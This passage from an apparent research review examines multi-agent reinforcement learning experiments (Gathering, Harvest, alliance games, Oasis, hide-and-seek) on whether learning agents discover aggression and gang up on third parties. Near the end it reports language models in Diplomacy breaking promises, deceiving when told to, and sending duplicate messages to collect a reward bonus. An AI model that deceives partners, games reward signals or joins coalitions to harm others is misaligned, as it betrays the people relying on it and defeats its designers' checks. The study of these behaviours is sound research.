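Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in many versions of the game. The versions differed in how many steps an apple took to grow back, which determined how scarce food was, and in how many steps a player stayed out of the game after two hits. Agents learned to fire more often where apples grew back slowly or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

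### When shooting pays

In Gathering, a longer removal time gives both players more reason to shoot first, although Leibo and colleagues call it "conflict-cost", which sounds like a deterrent. Removal harms only the player who takes the hits, and a longer one gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. The danger of a wound deters a chimpanzee because attacking exposes it to that danger, whereas in Gathering a rival can shoot a peaceful player as easily as an aggressive one.

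Suppose that each player picks h apples per step while both are in the game, and that one player alone would pick a. An attack takes k steps, during which the attacker picks nothing, and it removes the rival for N steps. Attacking pays when

N(a − h) > kh

The left side is what the attacker gains while the rival is away, and the right side is what the attacker misses while chasing and aiming. In an invented example, a player can pick at most one apple every two steps, and an attack takes 10 steps. The last three columns show the attacker's net gain or loss in apples.

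| Apples growing back per step | Each player in peace (h) | One player alone (a) | Removal lasts 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1 | +2 | +7 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 | +1 |
| 1 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

In this example, more food makes attacking less attractive because the attacker misses more apples while it aims and gains fewer extra apples from being alone. When apples grow back as fast as two players can pick them, the rival takes nothing the attacker could have used, so shooting wastes time however long the rival is gone.

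The rival can shoot too. In the top row, with a removal of 25 steps, one attack and one removal take 35 steps. Over that time, two peaceful players pick 10.5 apples each. If only one attacks, it picks 12.5 apples and its victim picks 5 while the attacker is aiming. If both attack, neither picks anything for 10 steps, and each then has an even chance of being the one left in the game, so each picks 6.25 apples on average.

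Shooting therefore yields more apples than staying peaceful, both against a peaceful rival (12.5 instead of 10.5) and against an aggressive one (6.25 instead of 5). Yet both players would do better if neither shot, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If removal lasts only 10 steps, staying peaceful is the better choice against either kind of rival.

### Estimating the payoffs

The rules of the actual game don't determine payoffs like these on their own, because the payoffs also depend on how well the agents aim, dodge and collect. Leibo and colleagues estimated them from the matches between peaceful and aggressive policies described in the first section. The peaceful policies came from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the aggressive ones from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. The researchers ran the matches separately for each combination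 of regrowth time and removal time.

Some combinations produced no social dilemma. Most of the others produced a prisoner's dilemma, so the players had both greed and fear as reasons to shoot. Fear is a reason because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a player who never shoots gets no such time.

One weakness of the method is that policies trained under scarcity may differ from the others in more than how much they shoot. For example, they might be better at reaching rare apples, which would raise their scores even if every shot missed. So the matrices are good evidence that the aggressive policies earn more in these conditions, but weaker evidence that shooting is the reason.

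### Patience, experience and larger networks

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards shot more. An attack gives up apples now for apples later, so it is worth less to an agent that discounts future rewards more. In the example with 0.6 apples per step and a removal of 25 steps, the attack gains 2 apples without discounting and about 1.15 with a discount factor of 0.99, but loses about 1.3 with a factor of 0.9. Where apples were very plentiful, even the agents in the experiment that gave more weight to future rewards didn't learn to shoot.

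Each agent learned from a stored batch of recent play. Agents with more experience to learn from, a million steps rather than 100,000, were less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues think this is because practice improves dodging more than aiming.

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity, and this finding drew the most attention. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track where the rival is going, which a small network has trouble learning.

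In a second game, Wolfpack, the same researchers found that abler agents cooperated more, so greater ability does not always lead to more aggression. Two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Wolves with larger networks made more joint captures. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

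In Wolfpack, the simple policy is to hunt alone. Extra capacity seems to have helped agents learn whichever behaviour required more attention to the other player, which was teamwork in Wolfpack and shooting in the other game. This difference wouldn't show up in a table of payoffs, because both games contain prisoner's dilemmas.

The Wolfpack result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the prey is also a player and what Leibo and colleagues count as cooperation is a joint attack on it. The designers rewarded captures directly, so the game doesn't show that competition produces coalitions, but it also doesn't show that more capable agents are gentler to third parties.

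Ability can also make attacks rarer without making them less deadly. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of simulated agents, the largest with more than 60,000. The agents had no reward to learn from. They gathered resources, reproduced with mutations, and could kill one another and eat what the victim was carrying.

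In one comparison, agents that could see their surroundings attacked about half as often as blind agents (0.015 versus 0.032 attacks per agent) but killed more victims per attack (0.73 versus 0.31). Multiplying these averages gives roughly 0.01 kills per agent in both populations, so counting only attacks would make the sighted population seem half as violent. The comparison is confounded, however, because blind agents sometimes clustered together, which made any attack likely to hit someone.

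### An orchard that agents can destroy

Apples always grow back in Gathering, but they may not in Harvest, the game from the previous section. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied an early version of Harvest in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. The chance that an apple grows back on a given step is 10% when more than four other apples are left within two squares of it, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps but doesn't directly change the shooter's or the victim's score.

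A single agent learned to harvest without exhausting the supply. Twelve agents learning together went through three phases:

- For about 900 episodes apples were plentiful. The agents found no benefit in shooting and quickly stopped.
- They then became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
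- From about episode 1,500 they began to shoot one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when there were more. The total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level.

This is the best evidence for claim 2, that learning agents discover that aggression increases their reward. The same agents, under the same rules, first learned not to attack, then to attack after their own overharvesting had made attacking worthwhile. A general bias towards firing wouldn't explain this change.

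The harvest recovered because agents removed from the game can't pick apples. If each agent played for an average of 50 steps before being hit, for example, only about eight of the twelve would be active at any time. As *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises the result, the orchard survived because agents excluded competitors, not because they restrained themselves. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the supply of apples before the episode ended.

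A bit of aggression therefore helped the agents as a whole, but they learned more of it than was useful. Perolat and colleagues estimated what shooters and non-shooters would earn in every possible mix of the two. Late in training, shooting earned more whatever the others did, so the only stable outcome was for all twelve to shoot. The average reward was highest with seven agents that didn't shoot. (One reviewer, in NIPS's published reviews (2017), thought the graph looked higher at six.)

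In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam. It settled in a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested there without exhausting the apples, while the others exhausted them across most of the remaining land. The armed agent collected more apples than the others did. Because the beam was the only difference between them, this is cleaner evidence for claim 1 than the payoff matrices from Gathering, though only for an attacker whose victims can't shoot back.

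Walls had a similar effect when all twelve agents could fire. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples. Its lead eventually faded where the regions were equally fertile, but on a map with one richer region the others never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage. An agent's gain from aggression can therefore depend on the map's layout as well as the amount of food.

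### Newer evidence on claims 1 and 2

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives payoffs for a two-player version of Harvest. Each player earns about 0.3 per step if both refrain from stunning each other and sometimes wait for apples to grow back. A player that stuns a cooperator and harvests alone earns about 0.9, and its victim earns −0.01. If both attack and overharvest, each earns 0.06. Defecting against a cooperator triples a player's reward, which strongly supports claim 1 in this environment.

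The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs don't meet one of the conditions in the first section, because two cooperators earn 0.6 between them while an attacker and its victim earn 0.89. The players would do better by taking turns stunning each other than by always cooperating. Keeping a harvester out may protect the supply, as in the game with twelve agents. Gathering has no supply to protect. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which still uses Gathering as a benchmark, describes aggression there as a waste of time that lowers total welfare.

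If agents attack because it benefits them, they should attack less when a hit has less effect. Two experiments fit this prediction. In a version of Harvest used by *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves the victim to a random starting point, and shooting fell towards zero under all but two of the algorithms. Some of those algorithms aim at fairness, however, so the weak effect of a hit may not be the only reason. Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from an attack, so that one attack no longer killed a healthy agent. Their agents evolved to attack less and forage more, and the populations grew larger.

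Claim 1 therefore holds only when the victim leaves behind food that the attacker can use and stays away long enough for the attacker to make up for the time it spent attacking. Scarcity doesn't guarantee these conditions, and it can also lead agents to avoid each other. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), a simulation of evolving predators and prey, scarcer food led more of the prey to prefer being alone.

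The evidence for claim 2 depends more on the learning algorithm than the early papers suggested. Leibo, Perolat and their colleagues used deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the future reward of each action and learn from stored experience. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the orchard's collapse and recovery with DQN, but they show only one run. When they used PPO, a popular policy-gradient method that learns only from recent play, the agents never got past the overharvesting phase, even with long training and different settings.

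Caftory and colleagues suspect that once every agent is greedy, PPO trains only on the results of greedy behavior. The slow policy-gradient updates described in the previous section may also contribute, since agents have almost stopped shooting by the time apples become scarce. Perolat and colleagues' agents kept choosing one action in ten at random during training, so they were almost certain to discover what shooting does when apples are scarce. Claim 2 is therefore well supported for DQN in small grid worlds, but it does not hold generally for agents that learn from reward.

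### Crude counts, free shots and lone agents

Beam use is a poor measure of aggression because it includes misses and random shots. Leibo and colleagues' agents kept taking one action in ten at random during training, so even an agent that had learned never to fire would still fire on about one training step in 80. The best argument for using the measure is that misses and random shots occur in every version of the game, so they can't easily explain why agents fire more in some versions than in others.

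The effect of scarcity may be partly due to idleness, since an agent with no apples in reach loses nothing by firing. Idleness is a much weaker explanation for why agents also fired more when removals lasted longer. Perolat and colleagues used a better measure than the amount of firing, which they call peace and define as the time that agents spend in the game instead of waiting out a removal. It reflects hits and ignores misses, though it doesn't show who fired.

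Firing the beam also carries no penalty. Shooters need no ammunition and don't risk injury, so the games may make aggression look more natural than it is. Perolat and colleagues reply that shooters lose time they could spend collecting apples, which they consider more realistic than subtracting points. One of the NIPS reviewers was unconvinced and asked for a comparison with explicit penalties. The size of the penalty would matter. In the example above, an attack with a 25-step removal earned 2 apples, so a penalty of 1 point per shot would cancel the gain even if both shots hit.

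Later versions of Harvest don't resolve the reviewer's point, because they changed more than the penalty for firing the beam. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), an agent hit by the beam is fined instead of removed. A fine doesn't keep a rival away from the apples, so a selfish agent has much less reason to fire, however small the penalty for firing. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a version with a large beam penalty and list Harvest among the games in which independent learners fail to cooperate. Heavily penalizing aggression evidently isn't enough to make agents leave apples to regrow.

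A proper test would still remove agents that are shot, but increase the penalty for shooting in small steps. Bejjani and colleagues' simulation is a partial substitute, because every action in it uses energy and water, and agents still evolved to attack. But it relies on natural selection, so it can't show how large a penalty would stop an agent that learns from reward.

The most basic limit of these experiments is that the agents don't belong to groups. In *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, a response to the Gathering experiment, Payne points out that the agents in Gathering cooperate or fight for individual gain. He thinks human cooperation and hostility to outsiders grew out of wars between groups, in which the larger side has a disproportionate advantage. An agent in Gathering has only one possible target, and in Perolat and colleagues' game every other player appears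 in the same red, so neither experiment can show whether agents would treat an outsider differently from a member of their own group.

That objection rules out using the results as evidence for claim 4, but claims 1 and 2 don't mention groups. For those claims, the simplicity of the games is an advantage, since no team reward or group label can explain the shooting. Newer environments allow further tests. In one version of Harvest in *SocialJax* (2025), by Guo, Shi and colleagues, the apples are in rooms with one entrance each, so a single agent can guard a room. In another version, each room has two entrances, so an agent needs a partner to keep the others out.

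## When learners gang up on a third party

Two agents can guard a room with two entrances only if they leave each other alone. This is a simple case of claim 3, that learning agents do their harm in coalitions. Forming a coalition is much harder for ordinary learners than attacking alone.

### Room for an alliance in a zero-sum game

As the first section explained, two players in a zero-sum game can't both gain by cooperating. With three players, a gain still has to come from somebody, but it doesn't have to come from one's partner. Suppose three players share a prize of 1 equally. Two of them can raise their shares from 1/3 to 1/2 by leaving the third with nothing. The payoffs still add up to 1, so the game is as competitive as before. (Subtracting 1/3 from every payoff makes them add up to zero.)

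Shah and Marden (2026), in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, study two players who compete with the same adversary over separate markets or territories. In some of these games, one player can give part of its budget to the other and both end up with more. Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, prove that such a gift can still benefit both players when they know the relevant budgets only roughly. But learners may fail to find an alliance that would benefit them.

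Hughes and colleagues, in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, explain why. They hold one player's policy fixed and call that player "stubborn". The other two are then playing a two-player game, and if that game is a social dilemma, the original game contains an alliance dilemma. They use the first section's test for a social dilemma but don't require steady cooperation to beat taking turns. They call a dilemma "strict" if it also meets that requirement.

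To see how common these dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games. Each player chooses between two actions. If all three choose the same one, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets a randomly set share, and the other two split the rest. They tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, ranging from always choosing one action to always choosing the other. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games, and 12% of those were strict. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable.

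The 54% figure applies to one very simple family of games, so we can't use it to estimate how often alliance dilemmas arise in real competition. It does show that they can arise in games that weren't specially designed to produce them.

### Two games that learners get wrong

In a game called Matching, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. If Eve always chooses 0, Alice and Bob can leave her with nothing by both choosing 1. In Odd One Out, the odd one out takes the whole prize. If Eve always chooses 0 in this game, Alice and Bob must not both choose 1, because Eve would then win.

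The table gives the payoffs for Alice and Bob, using the letters from the first section. Cooperating means choosing 1 in Matching and 0 in Odd One Out.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

Fear prevents the alliance in Matching. Suppose Bob cooperates 90% of the time. Alice earns 0.45 on average if she chooses 1, but about 0.48 if she chooses 0, because she still gets 1/3 when Bob doesn't cooperate. Choosing 0 is better for her unless Bob always cooperates, in which case her choice makes no difference. So learning moves Alice towards 0, which gives Bob more reason to choose 0 as well. Hughes and colleagues trained policies by gradient and found that the policies ended up earning 1/3 each from every starting point except the alliance.

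In Odd One Out, the problem is greed. If Bob chooses 0 with probability y, Alice earns y by choosing 1 and only y/3 by choosing 0. Bob faces the same payoffs, so both drift towards 1 and Eve takes everything. Alice and Bob could have averaged 3/8 each by independently choosing 0 three-quarters of the time, or 1/2 each by taking turns as the odd one out.

The outcome in Odd One Out also depends heavily on chance. Once Alice nearly always chooses 1, Bob earns almost nothing whatever he does, so he has little reason to change. An agent that learns slightly faster than its partner could therefore keep winning at its partner's expense. Hughes and colleagues found that small differences in starting policies or learning rates led to very different results.

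These failures reflect a gap in the usual definition of a stable outcome, the Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Getting 1/3 each in Matching is a Nash equilibrium, but Alice and Bob would both gain if they changed together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) points out that outcomes no coalition could improve on usually don't exist, because a player can belong to several possible coalitions with incompatible aims. If any two of three players can split a prize, for example, the one left out can always offer one of the others a better deal. An alliance therefore needs a way to keep its members from leaving as well as a way to form.

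### Trading chips and signing contracts

Hughes and colleagues found the same failure in a longer game, Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player must give one of its chips to another player or throw one away. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets 1/3. Two players who trade chips get 1/2 each, but either could accept the other's chips and give nothing back.

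Three independent learners soon stopped giving and settled for the three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one of them with a program that copied whatever one of the other two did. The copied learner learned to give, and it and the program got 1/2 each. An ordinary learner can therefore benefit from a partner that returns favours, but the independent learners didn't learn to return favours on their own.

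The remedy that Hughes and colleagues tried was a way to sign contracts:

1. At each step, an agent names a partner, an action it promises to take and an action it wants the partner to take. It can also decline to make an offer.
2. If two agents' offers match, the program blocks every action that would break the deal.
3. The agents learn which contracts to offer from the ordinary reward of the game.

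When two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently traded chips and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign them, their rewards swung during training as each competed to be in the winning pair. The victim was therefore whoever missed out on a deal, which is evidence for claim 3 but not for claim 4.

Hughes and colleagues tested contracts only in Gifting, but contracts should also solve Odd One Out. One contract could bind Alice to choose 1 and Bob to choose 0, and the next could reverse the roles. Alice and Bob would then each average 1/2.

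Blocking actions is a heavy-handed way to enforce a promise, so Hughes and colleagues also tried penalties. An agent that signed a contract had six steps to fulfill it and lost 1 point if it didn't. This was harder to learn because untrained agents act at random and often break their contracts, so they learn to stop signing before they learn to comply. The researchers got around this by making agents propose randomly chosen contracts some of the time. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, and later to trade them.

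In both versions, the designers supplied the institution that made promises credible, so the agents only had to learn to use it, which is much easier than inventing it. The harm was also indirect, since no agent attacked the third player or took its chips.

Independent learners sometimes do cooperate at someone else's expense. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning programs that set prices for competing sellers learned to collude without being told to. Nisan and Zerah prove that a broad class of learning rules can't produce such collusion, and that a different kind of rule can. Whether learners form an alliance may therefore depend on the learning rule, as learning to shoot did in Harvest.

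### Not knowing who is a friend

Baker used neither contracts nor copying programs. He changed the rewards during training and called the method randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP). Each episode begins with a fresh draw:

1. The program divides the agents into groups. With three agents, the options are one group of three, a pair and a single, or three singles, and each is equally likely.
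2. For each agent, it draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for every member of the agent's group, including the agent itself. It then scales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. The agent's training reward is the weighted sum of what the members of its group earn.
4. Every agent receives a noisy reading of all the weights, along with how noisy each reading is. The program sets the noise separately for each agent and each relationship, up to a maximum called σ_max.

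Suppose Alice and Bob form a pair, and Alice's weights are 0.75 for herself and 0.25 for Bob. If Alice earns 4 points and Bob earns 8, Alice's training reward is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Eve is alone, so her training reward is just what she earns. In the tests, every agent is in Eve's position, and its readings correctly indicate this.

The noise gives agents a reason to watch each other. If Alice knows that Bob shares her interests, she can cooperate without checking what he does. If she doesn't know, his behaviour is her best clue, since an agent that benefits from her success is more likely to help her. She does best by cooperating with agents that cooperate and defecting against those that don't. Once agents do this, even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate, because defecting now will lead its partner to defect later.

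Baker trained agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average. Agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. Agents trained with randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP) learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They learned to cooperate faster when σ_max, the upper limit on their uncertainty about how rewards were shared, was higher. When teammates shared rewards equally and there was no uncertainty, reciprocity never appeared.

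The agents' behavior also depended on whether they had the same information. When Baker gave both agents identical noisy readings, they went back to always defecting. When the readings differed but were equally noisy, the agents cooperated, often even with a partner that kept exploiting them. Reciprocity was also less stable when agents never trained against older versions of themselves.

In a three-player version, two agents played each round while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round and then paired it with a program it had only observed. RUSP agents usually cooperated if that program had cooperated with others and defected if it had defected. They had learned to use reputations, which would make it possible to gang up on an agent for its past conduct. (Baker later found that reputations emerged more reliably when some of the weights were negative, so that agents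 gained from others' losses.)

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result without sharing rewards. Their agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, half of them against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents learned to cooperate when they had to work out from the play which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to defect if the researchers told them, or if they only met other learners.

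Weis and colleagues explain this differently from Baker. An agent that adapts to its opponent during a game can be extorted, because the opponent can steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents try to extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation. So uncertainty about one's partner seems to encourage cooperation in more than one way, at least in a two-player game. But uncertainty isn't always needed, since Baker's agents cooperated just as well in Harvest and Cleanup when they knew exactly how they shared rewards.

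### Finding a partner and keeping it

Prisoner's Buddy, another of Baker's games, tests whether agents can form pairs. In each round, an agent chooses one of the others or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2 points, while the agent it chose gains 1. Sitting out earns nothing.

A pair is open to betrayal once there is a third player. Suppose Alice and Bob have been choosing each other, but Alice and Eve now choose each other instead. If Bob still chooses Alice, he loses 2 points and she gets 3 (2 from her match with Eve and 1 from Bob's choice), up from the 2 she earned before.

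In five-player games, selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. RUSP agents split into pairs, and most pairs that formed early lasted nearly the whole episode. They lasted longer when σ_max was higher. Pairs were also more stable when training divided the agents into groups than when all agents shared rewards with each other.

With five players, at least one is always left over, but that player can sit out and lose nothing. Because agents can form a stable coalition without attacking anyone, claim 3 requires evidence of harm as well as loyalty.

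### Three agents and food for two

In Oasis, the arena from the start of the first section, agents can also harm each other. It is a physics simulation, so eating, chasing and guarding food each take a long series of movements. An agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive. It starts with 20 units of health, the maximum, and loses one per step. The food supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, depending on the episode, and agents that eat at the same time split it equally. An attack takes 5 units from an agent close by and in front of the attacker. An agent can't eat and attack in the same step.

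An agent whose health falls below zero loses 100 points and spends 100 steps at the edge of the arena earning nothing. Dying therefore leaves it 200 points worse off than staying alive.

Three agents use up 3 units of health per step, more than the food can replace. Even if they shared the food perfectly, their combined 60 units of health would run out after 67 to 200 steps. Two agents use only 2 units per step and could live on the food indefinitely, so two of them have a strong reason to make sure the third always goes without.

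They can also kill another agent faster than it would starve. An agent with full health that can't eat starves in 21 steps, but a single attacker that never misses would kill it in four. Two such attackers would kill it in two, which gives the victim less time to hit back.

Selfish learners didn't take advantage of this. They died more often and earned less on average than RUSP agents, and the one that died most often accounted for close to a third of their deaths. As RUSP agents trained, the share of deaths falling on one agent grew. The 90% share mentioned in the first section came from agents trained with σ_max at 1. Agents trained with RUSP but without uncertainty showed weaker signs of a coalition.

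This took a lot of training. A thousand rounds of updates used about 3.8 million episodes, and each experiment ran for around half a day on eight GPUs and 2,000 CPUs. Even so, the RUSP agents didn't learn to work together as well as the arena allowed. When Baker trained agents in preset teams of two against one, the pair consistently controlled the food and earned more than the RUSP agents did.

The death counts leave some doubt about what the agents were doing, because agents can die of hunger as well as from attacks. An agent with a high share of the deaths may have been kept from food more than hunted. Evenly spread deaths also don't rule out alliances among the selfish agents, since Alice and Bob might gang up on Eve, and Eve and Bob might then gang up on Alice. But the selfish agents clearly had no lasting alliance.

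A more serious problem is that RUSP comes close to training the agents to form coalitions. With three agents, about a third of the training episodes contained a pair that shared rewards and an outsider that didn't, so the agents had often practised two against one before the test. But another third of the episodes had no reward sharing, so the agents had also practised playing for themselves. The experiment shows that a coalition can survive among agents that know they are selfish, but not that such agents would have formed one without that training.

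Still, the selfish agents faced the same shortage, could make the same attacks and suffered the same penalty for dying. Competition alone didn't lead them to form a stable coalition. The agents that formed one had learned to cooperate, and they used that ability against the third agent.

### How an average hides a victim

Baker's RUSP agents did better on average reward, the usual measure, but this average doesn't show which agents die. In a hypothetical 1,000-step episode, each death subtracts 200 points.

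| Deaths (Alice, Bob, Eve) | Alice | Bob | Eve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −200 | 600 |

Going from nine deaths to six raises the average by half, whether the agents have become more peaceful or two of them have shut Eve out completely. If one agent suffers 90% of the deaths, it dies more often than a selfish agent would unless the total falls by more than 63%. Researchers who report only the average could easily mistake the persecution of one agent for an improvement, so they should also report the reward of the worst-off agent.

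Cooperation doesn't always come at a third party's expense. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained over 12 points in groups of three. Any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, yet 57.8% of the agreements included all three players. The points could be shared three ways, whereas the food in Oasis couldn't keep three agents alive. Scarcity isn't the only difference, though, because people also bring a sense of fairness to a game, and these players kept the same partners for ten rounds.

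Labels had a modest effect on who was left out. The researchers described some players to the others as AI, although all were human. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI were part of the agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the other players. They also received less when included. This is some evidence for claim 4 in people, but Baker's agents had no such labels.

### Good odds are not enough

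Oasis also shows that the hypothesis that animals kill when numbers make it safe (the imbalance-of-power hypothesis) takes existing alliances for granted. Any two agents in the arena could outnumber the third from the first step, but the selfish agents didn't form lasting pairs to do so at any point in training. By contrast, male chimpanzees that come across a lone neighbour already have partners, and grooming and shared food have strengthened their ties.

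The odds explain when an existing party will attack, but not why its members avoid fighting each other. This gap matters more for learning agents than for chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee party often has many males and a common territory to defend. In a group of three learning agents, an agent's ally is also its main rival for the food.

### Learners that negotiate

Newer systems can also build alliances by talking. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a large language model, Qwen3-235B, as it learned to play Diplomacy through reinforcement learning. In this board game, seven European powers compete for territory and negotiate in private, and their promises aren't binding. The model received 1 point for each supply centre it gained and −1 for each it lost, plus a smaller bonus for holding more centres than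 it started with.

Yan and colleagues compared game records from early and late in training. Late in training, the model formally proposed alliances and issued ultimatums more often, and summaries written by other language models described coordinated alliances against Germany. When volunteers picked the later of two excerpts, a hint about the growing focus on Germany improved their accuracy by 41 percentage points. A related hint about aggressive moves against Germany gave no significant improvement in an automated test.

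This is the closest thing to a modern learner forming coalitions, but it is weak evidence that competition taught the model to form them. The model also earned 0.02 points for most messages, so 50 messages were worth as much as a supply centre. It learned to send duplicates, and some of the extra diplomacy may have been a way to collect that bonus. The model had also learned about alliances from text before it played any games. Only one run succeeded, and the model in a second run never improved.

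Being able to make deals helps in games of this kind. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models with no training in the game played a four-player game of conquest that only one player can win. An agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when it could not negotiate, and to 16.7% when it could negotiate with only a single partner, so the freedom to change allies also helped. The agents mostly attacked players other than those they negotiated with. Claim 3 predicts this of allies, but the agents might also have chosen to negotiate with players they had no reason to attack.

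The alliances were not very firm. O'Neill and colleagues' agents kept about 70% of their agreements, and telling them to deceive others when necessary raised their win rate to 32.7%. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that models playing Diplomacy broke, on average, between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. Claim 4 requires coalitions to become lasting groups, but in these games a player benefits from dropping an ally as soon as their interests diverge.

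## Teams fixed in advance: rivalry outside, cooperation inside

Alliances between learners break easily because each ally is also a rival. A designer can remove this problem by assigning teams before training and giving every teammate the same score. Many of the best-known multi-agent experiments work this way.

### How a shared score works

Suppose an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 5. Two strangers then face a prisoner's dilemma, because each scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does. The payoffs change if the agents are teammates who split their combined reward equally.

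| Alice | Bob | Alice's reward if they are strangers | Alice's reward if they are teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 2 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

As Bob's teammate, Alice gains 2 points by cooperating whatever he does. She doesn't need contracts, reputations or a partner who returns favours.

Rivalry with another team adds to this pressure. When one side's win is the other's loss, a badly coordinated team starts losing as soon as its opponents coordinate well, so its members can increase their reward only by coordinating better.

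A shared score can also make a selfish agent look like a parochial altruist. In a zero-sum contest between teams, the agent's own reward rises whenever it helps a teammate or harms an opponent, so it acts as if α were positive and γ negative.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider earned 1 point if no hider was visible to the seekers and lost 1 point if any was. The seekers got the opposite score. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

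The agents earned no reward for touching the boxes and ramps, but they learned to use them because each side's new strategy gave the other an incentive to counter it.

| Episodes of training (roughly) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
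| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The hiders divided up the work, often by each bringing a box to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

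The arms race didn't require teams, though. All six stages also appeared with one hider against one seeker, as long as the arena had randomly placed walls. Rivalry seems to have driven the new strategies, while the shared score explains why teammates helped each other carry them out.

### What the agents were able to do

The hide-and-seek agents could move, grab objects and lock them, but they could not injure anyone, so the lack of violence doesn't show that their rivalry was inherently peaceful. A designer helps decide whether rivalry can turn violent by choosing the action set, the list of moves available to an agent.

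In *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020), five guards defended a fort against five attackers, and every agent could fire a laser that killed opponents. The guards learned to fire continuously in front of the fort, and later to spread out so that no attacker could slip in from the side. The attackers then learned to use decoys. Most advanced on the right and drew the guards' fire, while one waited on the left for a chance to run in. Because part of each agent's reward depended on how its team did, the decoys could benefit from their apparent self-sacrifice.

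Newer experiments show similar teamwork. The defenders in *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) learned to concentrate their fire on one dangerous opponent, although they had no communication channel. Agents can also learn coordinated deception without weapons. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), an attacker learned during training to wait and lure a defender towards it.

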